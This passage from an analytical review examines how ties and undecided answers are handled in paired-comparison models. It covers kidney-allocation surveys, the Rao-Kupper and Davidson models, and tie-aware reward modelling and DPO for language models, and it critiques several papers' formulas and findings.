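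The coin flips can also be interpreted in more than one way. On a poster about the study, McElfresh and colleagues conclude that undecided participants did not prefer the two patients equally. The test rejects the hypothesis that these participants would have chosen at random, but they may still have found the patients nearly equal, since a person who sees only a slight difference may decide by it when she has to choose.

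McElfresh and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could ask for a coin flip, most did. If nine in ten people choose the lighter drinker, the Bradley-Terry model infers a large utility gap, 2.2, because so many of them agree, although most may think that one drink a week should not decide who lives.

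Forced answers are therefore a questionable standard for judging the other two treatments. They are useful for predicting what people do when they have to choose, but a request for a coin flip may more accurately reflect how people think a kidney should be allocated. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that forced choice could be unfair to people who drink slightly more than average.

### What forced answers add to the data

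When people have to choose, a slight but real preference should lead them to the same answer if they see the question again. If they instead go by whatever occurs to them at the time, their answers will often change.

Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1964 work by political scientist Philip Converse, who asked the same people the same political questions months apart. Many seemed to have no stable opinion, and their answers were close to random. Later research found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

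Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, looked for the same effect in choices about kidney patients. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up repeatedly, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. Participants could not answer that they were undecided. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

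People departed from their usual answer no more than about 1 per cent of the time on questions where nearly everyone agreed. They did so 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the three controversial questions in the second study. The rate was 5 to 10 per cent on the equivalent questions in the first study, where the patients differed in fewer ways. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered every repeated question the same way each time.

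An average of 14 per cent could arise if everyone had a preference and departed from it about one time in seven, or if about a third of people guessed every time while the rest never changed their answer. On the controversial questions, participants ranged from complete consistency to an even split between answers, and a single answer would not reveal who was guessing.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice after a message saying they were about to give that patient the kidney, and on the repeated questions they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. On the controversial questions, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one question compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The number of differences between the patients doesn't fully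 explain the inconsistency either, because people were 99 per cent consistent on one question where the patients differed in all five features.

Closeness between the two patients explained more of the changes in people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, then calculated a priority score for every patient. People changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores. This evidence is partly circular because the repeated answers were also used to estimate the weights, and inconsistent answers can themselves make two scores look closer.

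Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, by estimating the weights only from questions that did not repeat. They followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answer to the same question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly divided.

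Some of these reversals may be real changes of mind. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Some people came to rely more on their most important feature, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired. Others changed how they weighted the features substantially from session to session. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, a model trained on the first session became less accurate at predicting later answers, which random errors around a fixed preference would not cause.

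Reversals also limit how well a system can predict an individual's choices. Keswani and colleagues trained models on each person's own answers, and one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Neither study of reversals offered an undecided answer, so neither shows whether the people who changed their choices would have used one.

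Comparable evidence about chatbots comes from two datasets of ratings on scales from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a request is. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person rated two similar items at least 15 points apart.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36 per cent) were inconsistent, but this overstates the problem because the requests in many of those pairs differed in harmfulness. Among pairs with the same meaning, about 29 per cent of ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version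 of it.

These figures cannot be compared directly with reversals in forced choices, because someone may rate a reply at 60 one day and 80 the next and still prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues also had to judge why people were inconsistent, and the ratings alone cannot confirm their explanations. Of 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated an identical exchange differently, they attributed 25 to having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot.

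Random inconsistency would largely average out over many people, but in PluriHarms the less consistent half of annotators rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the most inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. They note that in more widely used preference datasets the same person rarely rates the same reply twice, so developers cannot check those datasets for this kind of inconsistency.

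## Comparison models that allow ties

Statisticians have long had to handle undecided answers, because people who compare foods or fabrics often can't tell two samples apart. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982), a review by one of the inventors of the Bradley-Terry model, argues that the right treatment of ties depends on the purpose. An analyst who only wants to test whether two products differ can drop the ties, which gives the most powerful version of a simple test. But ties matter when estimating market share, because people with no preference still buy something.

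P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) and Roger Davidson (1970) each extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability. Agresti (1992) notes that both papers used data from the same 1958 experiment, in which secretaries compared carbon papers for typewriters. The two models make different assumptions about ties, which determine whether it is safe to drop or split them.

### A threshold or a weight

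Rao and Kupper start from a judge whose senses are imperfect. The judge perceives the utility gap plus a random error:

$$D=u_A-u_B+\varepsilon$$

If the error follows a logistic distribution and the judge picks A whenever $D$ is positive, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. Rao and Kupper add a threshold $t$. The judge picks A only if $D$ is above $t$, picks B only if $D$ is below $-t$, and otherwise reports a tie. The chances of the two decided answers are then

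$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B-t)}}\qquad P(B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_B-u_A-t)}}$$

and a tie takes up the rest. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* describes $t$ as the judge's "threshold of sensory perception". Most papers report it as $\theta=e^{t}$, so $\theta=1$ means no ties. On this account, a tie means that the judge perceived a difference too small to act on.

Davidson's model does not describe what happens in the judge's mind. It follows from two requirements. One is that the odds of A winning against B should stay at $p_A/p_B$, the ratio of their strengths, even when people may report ties. The other is that the chance of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. If A wins with probability $kp_A$ and B with probability $kp_B$, the chance of a tie must be $k\delta\sqrt{p_Ap_B}$ for some constant $\delta$, the tie weight.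 The three probabilities add up to one, which fixes $k$:

$$P(A)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B+\delta\sqrt{p_Ap_B}}\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\delta\sqrt{p_Ap_B}}{p_A+p_B+\delta\sqrt{p_Ap_B}}$$

*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) points out that in Davidson's model, two equally strong options tie with probability $\delta/(2+\delta)$, and the decided answers on their own follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In Rao and Kupper's model, the decided answers don't follow Bradley-Terry, because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker option's wins. This makes the decided answers look more one-sided than the true gap between the options would make them.

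### What happens to a gap of 1

Suppose the true utility gap between A and B is 1, the tie weight in Davidson's model is 1, and $\theta$ in Rao and Kupper's model is 2 (a threshold of about 0.69). Two equal options would then tie a third of the time in either model. The last two columns show the gap that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would infer if an analyst dropped the ties or split them evenly.

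| Model of ties | A wins | B wins | Tie | Gap if dropped | Gap if split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Davidson | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Rao and Kupper | 57.6% | 15.5% | 26.9% | 1.31 | 0.90 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping the ties recovers the true gap of 1, since $\ln(50.6/18.6)$ is 1. Splitting them raises A's share to 66.0 per cent and B's to 34.0 per cent, which implies a gap of 0.66. Breaking each tie at random has the same effect on average. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping the ties overstates the gap by almost a third, and splitting them understates it by a tenth. An analyst who doesn't know why people reported ties therefore can't know whether either treatment gives the right gap.

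As in the kidney survey, this is because the result depends on how undecided people would lean if they had to choose. Suppose that forced answers would follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that 73 per cent of people would pick A. Davidson's model then implies that 73 per cent of the people who report a tie would also pick A. Rao and Kupper's model implies about 58 per cent, which is neither an even split nor the share among people who decided.

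Answers about a single pair can't show which model is right, because each model can fit any three percentages exactly. The percentages in the Davidson row imply a gap of 1 under Davidson's model but 0.75 under Rao and Kupper's. Very unequal pairs are more informative. At a gap of 4, with the same settings, Davidson's model predicts ties in about 12 per cent of answers and Rao and Kupper's predicts them in about 3 per cent.

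Bradley considered the choice between the models "a matter of intuitive appeal", since they give similar results in practice. That view is reasonable if only the ranking matters. Firth and colleagues explain that when every pair of options is compared equally often, Davidson's model ranks them in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. Splitting ties therefore gives the right order in a balanced tournament, although it shrinks the gaps between options.

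For the kidney exchange, the order of the scores was nearly all that mattered. Their size matters more in chatbot training, because the training objective balances differences in reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Chatbot data are also far from balanced, since many replies appear in only one comparison.

### Ties in language-model training

Developers have often discarded ties. For Meta's Llama 3, annotators graded how much better the chosen reply was, from "marginally" to "significantly". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the developers merged the top two grades and discarded comparisons with lower grades. In 2024, three papers proposed ways to keep such comparisons.

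Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, brought Rao and Kupper's model to reward models. They were mainly concerned with existing datasets, in which annotators had to pick a winner. If annotators pick at random whenever they would rather report a tie, a Bradley-Terry model infers the gap $\hat{g}$ from a true gap $g$ as follows:

$$\hat{g}=g+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-g}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-g}}$$

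With $\theta=2$ and $g=1$, this gives 0.90, as in the table. The added term always shrinks the gap towards zero, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.22 when $\theta$ is 2 and 0.96 when $\theta$ is 5.

The result depends on the assumption of random picking, which fits poorly with Rao and Kupper's account of ties. A judge who perceives a slight difference and has to choose would presumably use that difference to decide. Forced answers would then follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and there would be no bias to correct. In the kidney survey, the people who asked for a coin flip seem to have leaned towards the majority's choice, which is also evidence against random picking.

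Liu, Ge and Zhu's correction also seems to be applied in the wrong direction. At each training step, their algorithm takes the reward model's current gap, computes the larger true gap that would have produced it, and puts that larger gap into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training converges when the enlarged gap matches the data, so the model's own gap ends up smaller than it would have been without the correction. In the example, the data imply a gap of 0.90, and the model would converge to about 0.80 instead of 1. To recover 1, the loss would have to use a shrunken version of the model's gap.

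The method did improve results in the paper's experiments. With $\theta=5$, a very small language model's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 53 to 60 per cent. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 54 to 56 per cent of decided comparisons, depending on which AI judge compared the replies. If the algorithm does work in the wrong direction, these gains must have another cause, possibly that the altered loss makes the model learn faster from close pairs.

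Liu, Ge and Zhu also trained models on explicit tie labels. They had no human tie labels, which they call their main limitation, so they used two AI models to find ties in a public dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs as tied, while Qwen2 marked 3,553. The tie-aware method's advantage over standard training grew with the share of tied pairs in the data. Because the standard method had to treat every tied pair as if it had a winner, the comparison shows that modeling ties works better than forcing a winner, but not whether it works better than leaving tied pairs out.

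*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does make that comparison, using both classical models in direct preference optimization (DPO). Training still increases the score gap for pairs with a winner, but moves it towards zero for tied pairs. Chen and colleagues set $\theta=3$ and $\delta=2$, in the notation used here, so that equally good outputs tie half the time.

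In one test, a language model wrote 32 translations of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic measure scored their quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to standard DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the translations worse. With the tied pairs included, the tie-aware versions matched standard DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model. Results were similar for French translation and for summarising posts.

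Keeping the ties therefore didn't raise the best achievable quality, but it made the scores better calibrated. Chen and colleagues tested whether the trained models could distinguish clear pairs from tied ones among new translations, using Rao and Kupper's formula to classify them. After standard training on clear pairs, the model correctly classified 87 per cent of the clear pairs but only 33 per cent of the tied ones. After tie-aware training, it correctly classified 75 per cent of the clear pairs and 72 per cent of the tied ones. A model trained without ties tends to be almost certain which of two equally good translations is better. All these ties came from automatic scores, so the tied translations were near-equal by construction, and we can learn little from them about people who can't choose.

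Liu, Pan and colleagues took a simpler route, which doesn't need a threshold or a tie weight. They give each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "the same". If the label is $z$ and the model gives the first reply a chance $P$ of winning, the loss is

$$-z\log P-(1-z)\log(1-P)$$

For "slightly better", the loss is lowest at $P=0.75$, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. For a tie, the formula reduces to counting half a choice for each reply.

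The method requires the average label for a pair to equal the share of the population that prefers the first reply. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer that reply. They prove that, when this condition holds, finer scales have the same expected loss as forced choices but leave a model less room to fit random noise in a limited sample. In their experiments, finer labels gave more accurate reward models, and including some tied pairs also helped when the amount of data was held constant.

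The condition is demanding, though. It holds if undecided people would split evenly when forced to choose, but it fails under both classical models. In the example with a gap of 1, 73 per cent of people prefer A, but the average label is 0.66 under Davidson's model and 0.71 under Rao and Kupper's. Asking annotators to estimate what other people prefer might satisfy the condition, but it changes the question, because an annotator who is torn between two replies may still be confident that most people would prefer the first.

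### Ties that are good, bad or deliberate

More recent work tries to learn more from a tie than the fact that two options are close. *When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), returns to the idea of a threshold. It finds that even standard benchmarks contain many pairs whose difference in quality is too small for the labeler to detect, and argues that forced answers to these pairs add harmful noise. It proposes letting labelers "stay silent" by reporting a tie, then sorting the ties into "both good" and "both bad".

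This split adds information that a comparison lacks. The Bradley-Terry model and its two extensions depend only on the gap between scores, so two excellent replies and two dangerous ones produce the same tie. Pulling the gap towards zero doesn't determine whether a language model should write more replies of that kind. If a label also records whether both replies are good or both are bad, training can favour the good pairs and steer away from the bad ones. The paper proposes several training objectives that move a model towards replies with high rewards while limiting updates from unreliable comparisons. The split also separates two of the reasons people abstain.

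With these objectives, labels from small AI models produced better-aligned systems than forced choices from large AI models or human experts. The paper concludes that accounting for a labeler's limits matters more than using a more capable labeler. It also reports that the method can find ties in existing datasets without new labeling, which would make it cheap to adopt.

The small models could report ties and the large models and experts could not, so the result shows the value of allowing ties, not that small models are better judges. Some of the gain may also come from sorting ties by quality, which adds information. The method treats abstention as a failure to detect a difference, but a labeler may also abstain when one option is much more honest and the other is kinder by the same margin. Being better at detecting differences in quality would not help that labeler choose.

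*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) is a post summarising another 2026 ICML paper by the same authors, which deliberately uses ties to correct what a system has learned. The paper's theorems and experiments suggest that preference training makes a system care about every feature that correlates with real value in the training data, even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. If better replies tend to be longer, for example, the system comes to value length in its own right. Tie training adds pairs of equally good replies that differ in such features. Since a tie pulls the score gap towards zero, the system learns to give these features less weight.

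In these models, it matters a great deal that a tie means the person values both options equally. Suppose a person can't choose between a more honest reply and a kinder one, and still can't choose after the first reply becomes slightly more honest. If a developer labels both pairs as ties and the score is a weighted sum of honesty and kindness, the replies in each pair can score equally only if both weights are zero. Other comparisons would prevent such an extreme result, but these labels would still reduce the weight given to two things the person values highly.

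### When a tie does not mean equality

The largest body of evidence on what ties mean comes from Arena, a chatbot comparison site. Visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots, then pick the better reply or declare a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets with about 160,000 of these "battles", of which between 30 and 40 per cent were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the two chatbots are equally capable, and move their ratings closer together.

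Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order and predicted each result, including draws, from the ratings at that point. They then did the same without updating the ratings after draws. Average accuracy across the datasets rose by 0.5 to 3 per cent, depending on the rating system. These are relative gains, and one of the largest was only a rise from 42.8 to 45.1 per cent of results predicted correctly. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from ignoring draws.

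Tang and colleagues also found that chatbots with similar ratings were barely more likely to draw, which they take as evidence that draws do not indicate equal ability. But Davidson's model would predict much the same. If one chatbot wins 76 per cent of its decided battles against another, a gap of about 1.15, the model with a tie weight of 1 predicts draws in 30 per cent of their battles, against 33 per cent for equal chatbots. Most pairs in the largest dataset were probably closer than that, because the ratings correctly predicted the winner in only about 62 per cent of decided battles. The gain from ignoring draws also fits Davidson's model, in which dropping ties recovers the true gap and counting each as half a win for both chatbots shrinks it.

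The stronger evidence against reading a draw as a sign that two chatbots are equally good comes from the questions. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an AI model, rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest questions and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak chatbot and a strong one will both say Paris. That draw is poor evidence that the chatbots are equally good, although the two replies may well be. It could therefore safely be used to train a reward model, which scores replies, but not to rank chatbots on a leaderboard.

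A single tie weight or threshold for all comparisons is therefore too simple. An analyst can let it vary by question, but for any given question, both classical models would still predict the most ties when the options are equal. The kidney survey does not fit that pattern easily, because the two questions with the most coin flips were among the more one-sided.

These models fit even less well when options are incomparable. In the earlier small-improvement example, 95 of 100 people choose the better-paid legal career, A+, over the original one, A, but nobody can choose between philosophy, B, and either legal career. The best fit of Davidson's model has a tie weight of about 330 and predicts that 80 per cent of people choose A+ over A, and that about 90 per cent are undecided on each pair that includes B.

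That is closer to the answers than the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, but the utilities make little sense. The fit puts A+ about 14 units above A, with B halfway between them. The gap of about 7 between A+ and B implies odds of more than a thousand to one that anyone who does choose will pick A+. Nobody in the example preferred A+ to B, yet a program that acts on these scores would choose A+ every time.

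## Separate models for separate causes of indecision

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both treat an undecided answer as a sign that two options are close. McElfresh and colleagues instead wrote a separate model for each of several causes of indecision, then checked which one best predicted each person's choices between kidney patients. In economics, *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) had already given separate models for people who put off choosing because they can't settle between the options, find them unattractive or face too many. The kidney models add random noise, which lets an analyst fit them to real answers.

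### Five scoring rules

In each model, a person comparing A and B gives a score to each of three answers: A, B and undecided. Random noise shifts the scores, and the person gives the answer whose score ends up highest. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the usual assumption in choice models, the chance of an undecided answer is

$$P(\text{undecided})=\frac{e^{S_0}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}}$$

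where $S_0$ is the score for being undecided and $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores for choosing A and B. The chances of choosing A and B have the same form. The models differ only in how they set the scores from the utilities and a threshold $\lambda$.

| Model | Score for A | Score for undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | $u_A-u_B$ | $\lambda$ |
| Large difference | $u_A-u_B$ | $2\lvert u_A-u_B\rvert-\lambda$ |
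| Both bad | $u_A$ | $\lambda$ |
| Both good | $u_A$ | $2\min(u_A,u_B)-\lambda$ |
| No dominance | $\min_n(u_A^n-u_B^n)$ | $\lambda$ |

Swapping A and B gives the score for B. In the last row, $u_A^n$ is the value the person puts on A's $n$th feature, such as age. The score for A in that row depends only on the feature where A does worst against B. Without noise, a person in this model is undecided unless one option beats the other by at least $\lambda$ on every feature. McElfresh and colleagues included the large-difference model for completeness and call it counter-intuitive, since a much better option should be easy to choose.

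With the threshold at 0, the models predict these shares of undecided answers for a pair of good options and a pair of bad ones:

| Utilities | Small difference | Large difference | Both bad | Both good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 and 1.8 | 33% | 42% | 7% | 73% |
| −1.8 and −2 | 33% | 42% | 77% | 6% |

The gap is 0.2 in both pairs, so the two difference models make the same predictions for both. The both-bad and both-good models make different predictions because they depend on the level of the utilities as well as the gap. Adding ten to every utility would change their predictions, but not those of the Bradley-Terry model. Under these two models, an undecided answer is therefore evidence about how good the options are.

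McElfresh and colleagues write that a person in the small-difference model is never undecided when the threshold $\lambda$ is 0 or less. That is true only without noise. With noise, a threshold of 0 gives a 33 per cent chance of indecision between two equal options, as Davidson's model does with a tie weight of 1. The small-difference model with noise is the same as Davidson's model with a tie weight of $e^{\lambda}$ and a doubled utility gap. The gap doubles because it raises one option's score and lowers the other's by the same amount.

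The both-good formula doesn't quite match its description, which says a person is undecided when both utilities are above the threshold. For utilities of 4 and 1 and a threshold of 0, the formula gives only an 11 per cent chance of an undecided answer. It favours an undecided answer only when the worse option exceeds the threshold by more than the gap between the options, so the result depends on how close the options are as well as how good they are. A proof in McElfresh and colleagues' appendix uses different scores, which match the description and give 73 per cent for the same pair.

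The no-dominance model is the natural one of the five for incomparable options, such as those in the career example, where nobody could choose between philosophy (B) and either the legal career (A) or the same career with better pay (A+). Suppose pay is worth 10 in A, 14 in A+ and 0 in B, while fulfilment is worth 10 in B and 0 in both legal careers. With a threshold of −4, which lets an option win despite being slightly worse in some respect, the model predicts that 96 per cent choose A+ over A and that more than 99 per cent are undecided on each pair that includes B. Davidson's model could not reproduce this pattern because it gives each career a single utility, so a raise always moves a legal career closer to beating philosophy or further ahead of it, whereas in the no-dominance model no raise makes up for the missing fulfilment.

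### What undecided people do when they must choose

McElfresh and colleagues also needed to model forced choices. They assume that a person who has to choose still starts by drawing one of the three answers from the model. If the draw is A or B, the person gives that answer. If it is "undecided", one of two things happens. With probability $q$, the person keeps drawing until A or B comes up, and otherwise picks between A and B at random. The chance of answering A is then

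$$q\,\frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{S_A}+\tfrac12e^{S_0}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}}$$

The paper prints this formula with $q$ and $1-q$ swapped. The appendix repeats the error, but its flowchart matches the description in words. The mistake wouldn't affect how well a model fits, because the search covers all values of $q$ between 0 and 1, but it would reverse the meaning of the fitted value.

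In the both-good model with utilities of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 0, a person given a free choice picks A 42 per cent of the time, picks B 16 per cent and is undecided 42 per cent. When forced to choose, the person picks A 73 per cent of the time if $q$ is 1, the same share an analyst would get by dropping the undecided answers. If $q$ is 0, the person picks A 63 per cent of the time, the same share as splitting the undecided answers evenly. The account treats dropping and splitting as two extremes and uses the data to estimate a point between them. In the first kidney survey, the overall totals would put $q$ at about 0.5.

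The account also implies that a person's forced answers on a pair can be less one-sided than their decided answers, but never more one-sided, and that the favourite can't change. The first survey doesn't fit this well. On the question with the most coin flips, 81 per cent of decided answers went to the majority patient, but about 97 per cent of the undecided people seem to have leaned that way. This is only weak evidence against the account, because the account describes one person and not a group.

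### Fitting the models to individuals

For a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues generated random sequences of 40 pairs of patients, who differed in age (25 to 70), drinking (one to five drinks) and number of dependent children (none to two). Participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group could answer "flip a coin", while the other saw the same sequences and had to choose a patient to receive the kidney. In a few extra questions, one of the patients was already dead. After excluding people who chose the dead patient, each group had 132 members. The analysis also leaves out 26 people in the coin-flip group who never asked for a coin flip, because their answers can't help to distinguish causes of indecision, so 106 remain in that group.

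McElfresh and colleagues fitted every model separately to each person, using 20 randomly selected answers, and tested it on the other 20. They assumed that a patient's utility is a weighted sum of the three features. For comparison, they included a standard logit (the Bradley-Terry formula), a model that answers at random, and a small neural network. The table gives the share of people for whom each model predicted the test answers best, and each model's median test score. A person's test score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to their actual answers, so scores closer to 0 are better.

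| Model | Best for (coin flip allowed) | Test score | Best for (forced) | Test score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small difference | 27% | −0.85 | 20% | −0.47 |
| Large difference | 10% | −0.90 | 23% | −0.47 |
| Both bad | 8% | −0.88 | 1% | −0.56 |
| Both good | 21% | −0.83 | 1% | −0.55 |
| No dominance | 0% | −0.95 | 2% | −0.58 |
| Standard logit | 5% | −0.90 | 3% | −0.55 |
| Random | 1% | −1.10 | 5% | −0.69 |
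| Neural network | 28% | −1.15 | 46% | −0.49 |

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that no single model describes everyone and that some people are undecided for reasons other than seeing the options as nearly equal. They also conclude that some of their models describe people's choices better than the standard logit, whether or not people can ask for a coin flip.

The margins are small, though. A score of −0.83 means that the both-good model typically gave about a 44 per cent chance to the person's actual answer, compared with about 41 per cent for the standard logit. Over 20 answers, that difference makes the data about four times as probable under the both-good model, which is modest evidence about any one person. The paper also doesn't explain how its standard logit, which normally has no third answer, assigns a probability to a coin flip.

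Picking the best of eight models on 20 answers also depends heavily on chance. According to the text, the ranking uses the answers the models were fitted to, but according to the results caption, it uses the test answers. The caption must be right, because the neural network gave the fitted answers a typical probability of 96 per cent, far more than any other model, and would have come first for almost everyone if the ranking had used them. A person's "best" model is therefore the one that did best on those 20 test answers, and another 20 might well have produced a different winner. People's answers are also unstable, as Boerstler and colleagues found when they repeated kidney questions over two weeks.

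The neural network was the best model for 28 per cent of the coin-flip group, yet its median score in that group was worse than that of random answers. It probably predicted very consistent people well and, for the others, memorised quirks of the 20 answers it was trained on.

### Why the large-difference model fits

McElfresh and colleagues were surprised that the large-difference model did well, and that the both-good model did well only when people could ask for a coin flip. They suggest that some people may use the both-good rule only when a coin flip is available, or that their own modelling assumptions may be wrong.

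The doubled utility gap offers a simpler explanation for the forced group's results. If $q$ is 1, a forced answer depends only on the scores for A and B, not on the score for being undecided. The small-difference and large-difference models become the same model, with a gap of $2(u_A-u_B)$. The both-bad and both-good models become the standard logit, with a gap of $u_A-u_B$. The forced group's test scores split the same way, with −0.47 for both difference models and −0.55 or −0.56 for the other three.

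Doubling the gap shouldn't normally help, because the standard logit can double its weights and make the same predictions. But the fitting procedure limited the weights to between −1 and 1. If the features were scaled to run from 0 to 1, someone who cared only about age would have a gap of at most 1 between the youngest and oldest patients. The logit could then give the younger patient at most a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, even for someone who always chose the younger patient, while the difference models could reach 88 per cent. The paper doesn't describe the scaling, but such a limit would produce this pattern. If so, the difference models' advantage in the forced group comes from the limit on the weights and is not evidence about indecision.

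This explanation doesn't cover the coin-flip group, where the both-good model had the best median score without a doubled gap. The large-difference model fit 11 people in that group best, but its median score was no better than the standard logit's, so much of its success could be due to chance.

The limit on the weights may also have worsened the fit of the no-dominance model, which scores each option on one feature at a time and so produces smaller numbers than models that add up all three. If two patients have the same number of children, neither can beat the other on every feature, however much they differ in age and drinking. The model also ignores the size of a patient's advantages, so a patient who is 40 years younger but drinks slightly more gets the same score as one who is a year younger and drinks slightly more. The poor fit therefore counts against this formula more than against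 the idea that people are torn between conflicting reasons. Other models derive conflict from a person's several priorities instead of requiring one option to be better on every feature.

### Predicting a group's decisions

A kidney exchange or a public agency usually needs a rule for a whole group. McElfresh and colleagues tried two versions of this problem. In the first, 20 people represented a small panel of experts, and the models had to predict more answers from the same 20. In the second, 100 people represented a sample of a large population, and the models also had to predict answers from everyone left out of the sample.

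They compared a single model for everyone with two kinds of mixture. One fits a model to each person, picks a person at random and predicts that person's answer. The other contains two models, each with its own weights and cause of indecision, and learns how often to use each. The table shows the average test scores.

| Group model | 20 people, coin flip | 20 people, forced | 100 people, coin flip | 100 people, forced |
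|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small difference | −0.90 | −0.48 | −0.87 | −0.53 |
| Both good | −0.86 | −0.54 | −0.94 | −0.57 |
| Two-model mixture | −0.86 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −0.52 |
| One model per person | −0.90 | −0.51 | −0.94 | −0.56 |
| Standard logit | −0.88 | −0.54 | −0.94 | −0.56 |
| Neural network | −1.55 | −0.85 | −0.77 | −0.51 |

When coin flips were available, the both-good model tied for the best score with 20 people, but it did no better than the standard logit with 100. The paper says that mixtures beat single models with 100 people, but in the coin-flip group a single small-difference model slightly outscored the two-model mixture. The neural network, which did very badly with 20 people, came first with 100, by a clear margin in the coin-flip group. With enough answers to learn from, it found patterns that none of the five formulas captured.

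The mixture with one model per person is the most informative. It only matched the standard logit with 100 people and did slightly worse with 20 when coin flips were available. If the individual fits were accurate, combining them should describe the group better than a single formula for everyone. The result therefore suggests that the individual fits are very noisy, which is another reason to be cautious about the share of people assigned to each cause.

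The larger test provides less evidence about new people than its description suggests, because the reported scores combine answers from the 100 sampled people with answers from those left out. The sampled people supplied 2,000 of the test answers, and those left out supplied at most 1,280.

### What a coin flip leaves unclear

The both-good model fits a person who finds it painful to turn down either of two deserving patients, but it fits equally well a person who thinks both should have the same chance. McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge that either motive could explain a coin flip. The formulas describe when people ask for a coin flip, not why. Flanigan and Si cite the study as evidence that people can report indecision when they have the option. The data support that claim much better than they support any particular cause of indecision.

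Results from shopping experiments differ partly from those of the kidney survey. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) reports that consumers put off choosing more often when options are similar in value, when they are less attractive, and when neither is better in every respect. The small-difference model is consistent with the first finding. The other two don't match the kidney survey, where the both-good model fitted more people than the both-bad model and the no-dominance model fitted nobody best. However, the dominance finding may be unreliable, since later replications cast doubt on it.

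The two tasks also differ in whether people can reject every option. A shopper can defer and buy nothing, which makes sense when every product is poor, but a coin flip still gives the kidney to one of the two patients. Even among consumers, the cause of deferral depends on the situation. *Choice deferral can arise from absolute evaluation or relative comparison* (2015) reports three experiments that varied the payoffs or what participants knew about the options. Some conditions led people to judge whether any option was good enough, and others led them to judge which was best. The effects of the number and quality of the options depended on which judgment people were making. The shares from one kidney survey are therefore a poor guide to why people skip a comparison between chatbot replies.

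### Later work

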